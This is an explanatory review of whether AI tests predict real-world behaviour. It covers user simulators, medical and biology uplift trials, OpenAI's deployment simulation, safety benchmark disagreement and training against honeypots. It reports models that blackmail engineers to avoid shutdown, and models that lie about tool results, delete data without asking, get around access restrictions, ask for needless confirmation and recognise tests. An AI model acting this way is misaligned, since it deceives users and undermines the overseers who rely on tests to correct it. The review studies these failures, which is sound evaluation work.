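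GPT-4o, by contrast, wrote messages that were among the least human in style, but its average gap was only 9.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points between different groups of people. A team that needs to predict success rates should therefore check a simulator's predictions directly, rather than assume they are good because the simulator sounds human.

Success is also hard to define. People thought the agent had succeeded in 71 percent of the conversations that τ-bench's program marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33 percent of those the program passed. Zhou and colleagues treat this disagreement as a weakness of the program, which can reject a valid solution. But customers can't see the database, so they may leave happy even when the agent has changed the wrong order.

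Neither study can show whether simulated users would choose the right agent, because people talked to only one agent in each. *GAUGE* (2026) compared 25 agents and found that a judge model's satisfaction ratings put them in nearly the same order as an objective check of their success (rank correlation 0.94). But both measures came from the same simulated conversations, so the result is weak evidence about real customers.

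*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how models rank. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four models without knowing which was which, and GPT-4o then played each of those people in the same experiment. The simulated participants ranked the models in the same overall order as the people did. They were much worse at predicting what a particular person would prefer, agreeing with that person's judgements far less than those judgements agreed with each other. They also chose different topics to talk about. Simulated users may be good enough for dropping a weak model, but they are a poor guide to any one user.

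### Medical advice

Many tests also leave out the conversation and measure only what a model knows. To benefit from that knowledge, a person has to ask for it, understand the reply and act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's knowledge people obtained through the first two steps.

Researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache, and asked what kind of care the patient needed and which conditions might be responsible. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website. Doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario and listed the relevant conditions. The researchers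 also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and to simulated patients who could consult the models.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Person using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. Testing the models alone could not have shown this, because such a test has no control group. A model's benefit to people depends on how well they would manage without it, as well as on what the model can do.

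In transcripts of their conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition about 69 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent when they had the full scenario. One reason is that people left out details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the person never mentioned further symptoms.

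The larger loss came afterwards, when people left about half of those correct suggestions out of their final answers. One reason is that they had to pick the right condition from a mostly wrong list. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation, on average, and only 34 percent of those were relevant. One match was enough for an answer to count as correct, but people listed only 1.3 conditions on average. The models could also be inconsistent: when two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

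If people kept losing information at the same rate, a model that was right every time would raise their score only to about 36 percent. A model that asked about missing symptoms, or gave one clear recommendation, could help much more, but medical exams don't test either skill. Bean and colleagues scored the models on exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. In several cases, people scored below 20 percent with a model that had scored above 80 percent on the exam questions.

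The simulated patients were little better as a proxy, even though they held a conversation. Each scenario was run ten times with each model, and in 26 of the 30 scenario-model combinations the simulated patients were either always right or always wrong about the level of care. Real people varied much more. Where simulated patients' accuracy was 10 points higher, real people's was only 2 to 3 points higher, and for naming conditions the two were unrelated.

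### A laboratory trial

Advice can be harder to follow than to understand, especially when it involves skilled manual work. Biosecurity researchers worry that language models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, and benchmark scores had suggested that the help might be large. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, a leading model outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists.

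Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that served as a safe stand-in for more dangerous work. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet, and the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The staff judging the results didn't know who had used a model.

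The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of 77 people with models did (5.2 percent), compared with five of 76 without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95 percent interval 0.24 to 2.62). Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent with models and 12 percent without. They greatly overestimated how many people would succeed, but the interval is too wide to rule out their prediction that models would multiply the success rate by about 2.3.

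The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without (p = 0.059 in a one-sided test for benefit). Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant, but that comparison excludes people who dropped out, so randomisation no longer fully protects it. An analysis of all five tasks together, which the researchers designed after seeing the data, estimated that models multiply success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

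People with models also got further. For 21 of the 22 recorded steps, a larger share of them reached the step than of people without models. The 22 comparisons aren't independent, because they follow the same people from one step to the next. Progress through the steps is a proxy for finishing, and in this trial more progress did not lead to more people completing the core tasks.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran a test that falls between a benchmark and a laboratory experiment. Their 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, spending up to 13 hours on the longest, with some of the same models that Hong and colleagues used. Access to models multiplied the novices' accuracy by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice, so here too people did not get the full benefit of the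 models.

The two studies used different tasks and measures, so their ratios aren't strictly comparable. But the much larger effect in the computer-based study suggests that adding people to a test isn't enough if the test still leaves out the physical work. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. Over the eight weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while participants without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

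### Experienced programmers

Programmers can usually ask good questions and judge the answers, so we might expect them to lose less of a model's test performance when they use it. Benchmarks and earlier experiments suggested that AI would speed them up. In one experiment, programmers with an AI assistant built a basic web server 56 percent faster, but the task was small, self-contained, and of a kind common in models' training data.

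In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) used real work instead. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks from large software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

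Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (interval 2 to 39 percent). The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and after finishing they still thought AI had saved them 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39 and 38 percent.

The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts had a correlation with the actual times of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But they were wrong about whether AI would help, just as a surrogate can predict which patients will do well and still fail to predict a drug's effect.

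Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. They also knew things about their projects that the AI didn't, which made its help less useful. In an unfamiliar project, or a new one with lower standards, the same tools might well have saved time.

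### Have newer models made these results obsolete?

The strongest objection to all three trials is that their models are out of date. Bean and colleagues collected their data in the autumn of 2024, and the other two trials ran in 2025. A newer model may ask patients better questions or write code that needs less correction. It may also do the whole task itself, without a person who could lose information along the way.

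Programming provides some evidence of this. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. For ten developers from the first study, tasks took 18 percent less time with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more). For 47 new developers, tasks took 4 percent less time (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR believes the true savings are larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made this selection problem worse.

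Asking developers is easier, but in the first study they were wrong about the direction of the effect. In a later survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group, possibly because they knew how unreliable such estimates had been.

The models that failed to help people in 2024 already had excellent exam scores, so a newer model's higher score on the same kind of exam would be weak evidence that it does help. But the old trials can't show that today's models don't help. Finding out requires new trials, which must be large if success is rare. If 6.6 percent of people succeed without a model, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, compared with about 76 in the trial by Hong and colleagues, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

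How to act on an uncertain result depends on the decision. A health service considering a chatbot for patients should want evidence that it helps, and the medical trial found none. A developer deciding whether a model could help someone cause harm should want evidence that it doesn't, which an interval reaching 2.62 can't provide. For customer service, Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, which is to use simulated users for a broad comparison of agents and then repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the agents rank in the same order.

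## Do safety tests before release forecast misbehaviour after it?

A developer with millions of users can build its tests from records of what they wrote instead of inventing users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's records to forecast how often new models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

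*Deployment simulation* replays old conversations with a new model. Researchers pick a user's message at random from recent conversations with the current model and delete everything after it. The new model writes the next reply, and a grader model checks it for each kind of misbehaviour. If the grader flags 20 of 100,000 replies for hate speech, the forecast is 20 per 100,000. After release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real replies.

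The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from August 2025 to March 2026. The grader checked them for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned.

### Replayed conversations against hard prompts

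Before a release, OpenAI also tests models on Challenging Prompts, its name for real messages that made earlier models misbehave. Failure rates on these prompts are a poor guide to failure rates in ordinary use, but they might still show whether a new model will be better or worse than the last one.

In 13 comparisons between one release and the next, the real rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7. For help with violent crime, the hard prompts predicted the wrong direction from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Unsafe answers to them rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent, while the real rate fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted a fall from 26.1 to 14.3 per 100,000.

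The gap between 92 and 54 percent is less reliable than it looks. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and the hard prompts in 7. Both percentages also count only rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and nobody knows before a release which rates those will be. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

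Another advantage of deployment simulation is that it forecasts an actual rate. Here are six of its 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
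| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first three forecasts are impressive, especially the one for lying about tools, a behaviour that became three times as common. The last three are less accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2. *Calculator hacking* means using a web browser tool to do sums while pretending to have searched for something. Its forecast was 21 times too low. The forecast was also below GPT-5.2's rate, which implied that the behaviour would become rarer, but it became three times as common.

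### Why a correlation of 0.91 is not enough

Across 60 forecasts (20 kinds of misbehaviour in each of three releases), the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91. Williams and colleagues calculated it on a log scale, so predicting a rate of 2 when the real rate is 1 counts as the same error as predicting 200 when it is 100.

This correlation is high mainly because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. GPT-5.4's real rates range from 2.2 to 322.3 per 100,000, and the common kinds were mostly common in earlier models too. Any forecast that reflects these differences will correlate highly with the real rates. For GPT-5.4, deployment simulation has a correlation of about 0.88, and reusing GPT-5.2's rates unchanged has one of about 0.87.

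A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what will change. For the 27 comparisons with hard prompts, the correlation between the predicted and real changes is only about 0.6 (an *R²* of about 0.36). Some of that shortfall must be noise, since a few of these behaviours are very rare, but this figure is more relevant for that decision than 0.91.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10, half of the forecasts will be above 15 or below 6.7. That is good accuracy for behaviour this rare, but the error is as large as the changes the method is supposed to detect.

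Williams and colleagues registered a test in advance to compare the simulation's forecasts with an assumption of no change. The test scores each forecast by how unlikely that forecast made the number of cases the grader later found, then averages the scores over the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), so the test gives no evidence that the simulation forecasts better than assuming no change.

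Common behaviours dominate this score. The simulation did much worse than the old rate on fabricated facts and much better on lying about tools, and the two differences almost exactly cancel. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have come out ahead, so the result doesn't show that it is useless. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5 times, but on only 3 of the 9 that changed less. When a behaviour's rate barely changes, the old rate is already an excellent forecast, and any flaw in the simulation makes its forecast worse.

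The researchers revised their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before any of them had seen the real rates. They corrected two errors after seeing the results. The table gives the p-values at each stage, and a small value favours the simulation.

| Version | Against assuming no change | Against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts registered on 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
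| Revised on 20 April, before seeing the real rates | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Corrected after seeing the real rates | 0.66 | 0.047 |

In one of the errors, Williams and colleagues miscopied GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. They report all three stages and warn that the last result against hard prompts doesn't count as confirmation. The forecasts that existed before release did not clearly beat either alternative.

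The hard prompts were also at a disadvantage in this comparison. To turn their failure rates into predicted real rates for each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fitted a line to data from only three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the real one, or because users of the new model say different things from users of the old one. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Both the model and the conversations matched deployment, so any remaining error came from the environment or chance. They also had GPT-5.4 answer older GPT-5.2 conversations in the same environment. Comparing the two results isolated the effect of the conversations.

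The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main problem was software that ran the model differently from the live product, and they say they have since fixed it.

This is encouraging, because a developer can improve its software more easily than it can predict what users will say. The developer can also look for such problems before a release by replaying the current model's conversations with that same model and comparing the resulting rates of misbehaviour with the known ones.

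Using that check to correct the forecast would have made it more accurate for harassment but less accurate for sexual content, so the environment's errors can't be assumed to stay the same from one model to the next. The simulated rate of harassment for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000, and the real rate was 56.0. The simulation predicted a fall of about 3 percent for GPT-5.4, from 37.6 to 36.5. Applying that fall to the real rate of 56.0 gives 54.4, which is much closer than 36.5 to GPT-5.4's real rate of 63.4.

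Using older conversations was a smaller problem, but rates of misbehaviour did drift. The rates typically varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI adjusted its instructions to the models during that time. Williams and colleagues used conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have been better.

### Simulating an agent's tools

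The environment is hardest to reproduce when a model uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, and letting an unreleased model make them on live systems would be too risky. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools, as ToolEmu does, for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the real end of a session beside a simulated one and asked which was real. A perfect imitation would fool the judge half the time. The basic imitation fooled it in 11.6 percent of comparisons. They then gave the imitating model four kinds of help: the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services. With all four, it fooled the judge in 49.5 percent of comparisons.

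A session can look real even when the imitated tools get the underlying data wrong, as they often did in *EnvSimBench*. The copy of the code should help prevent such errors, because the imitating model can run many commands on it instead of guessing. The rates of misbehaviour are better evidence than how real a session looks, and when the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4, the simulated rates were close to the real ones.

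OpenAI has since used deployment simulation for later models, including GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, applies it to 54,218 coding tasks from inside the company. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 simulated sessions with Astra and 73 with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran in the same simulation, so any error that affects them equally cancels out, which makes the comparison more trustworthy than either rate.

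However, the simulation may not have affected Astra and Sol equally. Astra's written reasoning mentioned a possible test in 9.6 percent of its sessions, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol. That result is reassuring only if a model's suspicion of a test usually appears in its written reasoning, and according to the same document, Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol had.

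### How often models take the simulation for a test

Models can behave better when they recognise a test, so Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable their simulation was. They gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.38 percent of the real conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for homework help. OpenAI reports that it labelled 5.1 percent of the simulated conversations as tests.

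For ordinary tests, which included coding tasks, mathematics problems and tests of whether a model will deceive or cheat, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 percent. The format was often enough to show that they were tests, for instance an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

These figures show what a model can work out when asked, not what it thinks about during a task. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 explicitly mentioned that someone might be testing its alignment in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of the alignment tests and 0.018 percent of real conversations. Even the lowest test figure is more than 60 times the rate in real conversations. The simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

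### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. WildChat gave users free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. When the WildChat forecasts were used to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. WildChat can therefore help an outsider tell common problems from rare ones, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two similar models. It may also work less well for models from companies other than OpenAI, because its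 conversations were with the models behind ChatGPT.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning. The average error for the dishonesty-type behaviours was a factor of 3.1 when the reasoning was hidden from the grader, compared with 2.5 when it was visible, but the difference could be due to chance.

### What replayed conversations miss

Each simulation produces only one new reply, so it misses cases where the new model gives a slightly odd answer and the conversation gradually goes wrong over the next ten messages. Simulating several turns made little difference in preliminary experiments, but it could matter more for agents that work for hours. After incidents with such a model, OpenAI advised matching tests to the length of real sessions as well as their content.

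Rare events are a more basic problem. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 10 percent chance of containing it. Developers could replay a larger share of riskier conversations and correct the estimate for this, but only if they know which conversations are risky.

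Old conversations also contain few requests for things the old model couldn't do. A new model that can run a company's accounts will receive requests that nobody made of the old one. The study covers four models in one series from one company, which is a narrow intervention class. Williams and colleagues caution against applying the results to a model with very different abilities.

The method can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour if someone searches the simulated replies for them. An automated search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But this is a single case, tested in hindsight, and the behaviour was very common in that model, so it is weak evidence of whether the search would find something subtle.

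The sample also leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and software that uses the model directly. If people with harmful aims prefer temporary chats, the real rates of misuse are higher than those in the study.

Finally, the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so it can be wrong about both in the same way. Suppose it wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 harmless replies, and a new model cuts the true rate of a harmful behaviour from 3 per 100,000 to 1. The measured rate then falls only from 13 to 11. A forecast could match that measured rate exactly and still look only slightly better than assuming no change, even though two thirds of the harmful behaviour had disappeared. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier work, but at rates this low, even a very accurate grader can flag more harmless replies than harmful ones.

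Even with a shared grader, deployment simulation is much easier to check than most safety tests because developers can compare its forecasts with what happens after release. Like the random audits of shipped changes, this comparison regularly gives developers new outcomes to help them judge the next forecast.

### From refusal rates to real rates

Companies choosing a model usually have to rely on published safety benchmarks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. It found that 79 percent relied mainly on pass or fail rates and 81 percent tested only for risks the designers had listed in advance. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm.

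A pass rate doesn't reveal how often users will meet the problem, so Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. Self-harm came up in 0.05 percent of WildChat conversations and sexual content in 5.93 percent. The products are about 1 per 100,000 for self-harm and 900 per 100,000 for sexual content. (The review's own table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

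The calculation shows that similar refusal rates can mean very different amounts of exposure. But it assumes that a model refuses real requests as often as test requests, which may not hold because benchmark designers tend to write unusually blatant test requests. Replaying real conversations avoids that assumption.

### Do safety benchmarks agree with one another?

If several benchmarks all measured general safety, they should rank models similarly. Li and colleagues found no sign that four benchmarks for agents ranked twelve models similarly. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran a larger check with up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025.

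The researchers used four benchmarks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and identifies which were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Only five models completed AgentDojo, so the main comparison covers the other three benchmarks. The scores below are for four of the 18 models that completed all three, on a scale where 1 is safest.

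| Model | R-Judge (safe records recognised as safe) | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, the worst on this R-Judge measure and the second worst on InjecAgent. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which favours a model too weak to finish the task. The benchmarks also test different behaviours, so their disagreement doesn't make any of them invalid. But a company that chose its model using only one of these benchmarks could easily have chosen a different model if it had used another.

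Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no rank correlation (0.02) between how well a model did on AgentHarm and how well it recognised safe records. The correlation across their first seven models was −0.64, which they had taken for a trade-off. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

The audit also found a flaw in R-Judge's official score. The score is F1, which combines *precision* (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with *recall* (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). A model that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, here 52.7 percent. Its score is

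F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690.

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. o3-mini, which recognised 97 percent of safe records, scored only 0.702. Averaging a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records would solve the problem, since always answering "unsafe" would then score 0.5, the same as guessing.

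### Do they agree with anything else?

Wang and colleagues then compared the scores with results from outside the four benchmarks, adjusting for each model's scores on two knowledge tests. AgentHarm scores correlated with resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, with a rank correlation of 0.72 across 19 models (95 percent interval 0.17 to 0.97). Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so this supports AgentHarm as a test of that behaviour, but not as a measure of safety in general.

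None of the three benchmarks clearly predicted whether a model would blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. The correlations ranged from about 0 to 0.37, depending on the benchmark and how the researchers scored it. The study tested only about 20 models, so it could easily have missed a moderate correlation. The fictional scenarios are also tests, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that a benchmark predicts harm in real use.

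### The effect of the scorer

Benchmarks can give different results because they use different prompts or because they score the answers differently. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) separated these two causes in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They applied the scoring methods of five benchmarks, all based on AI companies' usage policies, to the prompts of all five, which gave 25 combinations. They scored the same answers from 13 open models all five ways, so differences between scoring methods could not come from the models' randomness.

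Changing the scorer altered the measured rate of unsafe answers more than changing the prompts did, with a typical standard deviation of 15.5 points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. The scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models, so the ordering is uncertain, but the scorer's effect is plainly large. For prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the share of unsafe answers was as follows.

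| Scoring method | Answers scored as unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench counts an answer as unsafe only if it gives specific harmful details. A model that explains in general terms how data breaches happen would therefore fail ForbiddenQuestions but pass JailbreakBench.

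A harsh scorer might still rank models correctly, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared rankings, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely distinguished the models. The safest and least safe models stayed near the ends of the ranking in every combination. The middle was much less stable, and one model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. Three of the 13 were versions whose developers had removed the tendency to refuse, and almost any test can distinguish those from an ordinary model, but a company is more likely to be choosing between two models in the middle.

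Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. The average rank correlation was 0.84 for fraud; 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence; 0.37 for political campaigning; and 0.29 for privacy. But within a single benchmark, models' ranks on privacy had a correlation of 0.69 with their ranks on other harms. A privacy score therefore reflects which benchmark produced it more than how the model handles privacy. A company worried about leaks of personal data would do better to replay its own past conversations with each candidate model and have people read a sample of the answers.

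## What happens to a proxy once models are trained on it or recognise it?

Even a test that predicts real behaviour well can stop doing so once developers rely on it. They use test scores to choose between versions of a model, and often to train the next one. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests. Training a model on test scores is much like adjusting a drug thousands of times until its surrogate endpoint looks right, which nobody does in medicine. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

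### Raising the score without improving the model

Suppose a health chatbot's test score has two parts:

score = quality + trick.

The trick could be padding answers to satisfy the grader. A company builds nine versions of the chatbot, one for each combination of quality (60, 62 or 64 points) and use of the trick (none, half or full). It then keeps the three versions with the highest scores.

| Most the trick can add | Correlation between score and quality | Average score of the three winners | Average quality of the three winners |
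|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.97 | 64.5 | 64.0 |
| 4 points | 0.71 | 66.7 | 63.3 |
| 10 points | 0.37 | 72.0 | 62.0 |

When the trick can add at most one point, the company picks the three best versions. When it can add as many as ten, the company picks the three versions that use it fully. Their average quality is no better than if the company had chosen at random, but their scores are 7.5 points higher than those of the winners in the first row.

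A company can move down this table without meaning to. Training on the score reinforces whatever raises it, and a model may learn to write longer answers more easily than it learns better medicine. The company may still be relying on the 0.97 correlation it measured at the start.

Longer answers can score higher on HealthBench, a test of health advice, because they have more chances to meet the grading criteria, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. Without the adjustment, GPT-5.5 scores 58.4 and the newer GPT-6 Astra scores 56.9. With it, Astra leads by 58.3 to 56.5. GPT-5.5's answers were about 550 characters longer on average, but some of that extra text may have been useful, so the adjusted ranking could also be wrong.

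### Teaching Claude Why

The best controlled evidence on training against a safety test comes from Anthropic. In 2025 the company reported that models from across the industry sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional dilemmas to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried several ways of training this behaviour away in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), then checked whether the improvement extended beyond the test.

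Their main test used three *honeypots*, scenarios that give a model a tempting chance to misbehave. The model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5, whose initial training came before Anthropic published the scenarios, so neither model could have read about them there. These are the results for Sonnet 4. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

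| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

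The last two models both scored about 1 percent on the honeypots, but they behaved differently in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Training on dilemmas similar to the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour there. The model trained on the advice conversations did best in the audits, even though those conversations only required it to talk, while the honeypots required it to act.

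Dissimilar examples were not enough by themselves. Claude had rewritten the answers in the advice conversations to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, the trained model still misbehaved 19 percent of the time, barely less than with no extra training. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

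A released model showed the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like the honeypots, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. The audits are also tests, so they can't measure how often any of these models would misbehave in real use, but they did show that the honeypot score had become misleading. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

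One way to ensure that a model wasn't trained on a test is to write the test after training ends. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra with a test of whether an agent respects warnings and access restrictions. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around them in 64 percent of runs, and Astra in 19 percent. This protection lasts only until developers use the results to shape the next model, because they are then selecting on the test.

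### Can models tell when they are in a test?

Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on dilemmas like the honeypots. When given such scenarios, both often mentioned that they might be in a test. Anthropic withheld the full results for Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour (system card, quoted in Willison, 2025). The training may have made the scenarios easier to recognise, but it can't be the whole explanation, since later models without it also recognise many tests.

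This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) measured it by giving models transcripts of conversations and agent tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asking how likely each was to be a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher rating than a randomly chosen real case. Random guessing would score 0.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

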